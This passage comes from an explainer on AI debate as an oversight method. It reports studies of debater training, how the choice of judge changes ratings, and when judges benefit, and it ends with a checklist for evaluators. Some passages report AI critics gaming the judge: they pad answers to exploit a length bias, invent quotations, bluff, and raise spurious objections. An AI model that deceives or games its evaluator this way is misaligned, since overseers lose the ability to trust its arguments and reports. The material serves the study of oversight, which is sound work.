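| the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Accuracy also didn't collapse afterwards, which is more useful because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

To see which player was improving, Kenton and colleagues played each proposer checkpoint against the critic from the same point in training, and from 5% earlier and 5% later. The proposer kept improving against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic kept improving against a given proposer until about 25%. They saw no clear cycles, but they paired only nearby checkpoints, so they couldn't have detected cycles among checkpoints further apart.

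The result also depended on keeping the critic from winning too easily. In early runs with no word limit, the critic's texts grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for longer texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations and bluff, and the judge often believed it. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will produce debaters that exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose during debate training, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

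### Changing the judge

Debaters' win rates and ratings depend partly on who judges them. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge their debate tournament again. Each judge produced different win rates, ratings and accuracies, and some of the 20 debaters changed rank. Stronger judges spread the ratings over a wider range because they distinguished better between good and bad arguments. The rating formula mattered far less. TrueSkill, which also tracks the uncertainty of each player's strength, gave the same ranking as Elo, and its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.989 with the Elo ratings.

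Ratings from model judges only roughly matched the results with human judges. Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates by three of the debaters, which the model judges had rated at 141, 79 and −60. People were clearly more accurate with the first debater than with the other two. They were about equally accurate with the second and third, although a 139-point gap should mean that the higher-rated debater wins 69% of the time. The debates covered different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of this.

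Even with identical debaters, a debate can help one judge and mislead another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, generated debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading one:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
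|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All the falls were statistically significant except Claude Sonnet 4's (p = 0.068). The people had more room to improve, since about half of them started with a false belief about the topic, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. When prompts gave the model judges false beliefs half the time, so that they also started near 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points and Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

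Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a condition that may predict when a judge will benefit from hearing a critic. They tested five pairs of a strong debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed a solution, and another, the critic, could agree or disagree. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without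 checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

An evaluator who wants to rate debaters on questions without known answers should therefore test the link first, on similar questions whose answers are known:

1. Rate the debaters with both exchanges and a word limit.
2. Have each debater argue against a copy of itself, and record how often the judge is right.
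3. Check whether accuracy rises with the rating across the whole range of debaters.
4. Repeat the test with every new judge, and at intervals during training.

The remaining weakness is that step 3 relies on questions that someone can already answer. Debate would be most useful for questions that nobody can answer, and a judge may be easier to mislead about a value judgment or an open research question than about a short story or a mathematics problem. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to such questions the most critical kind of transfer still unresolved.
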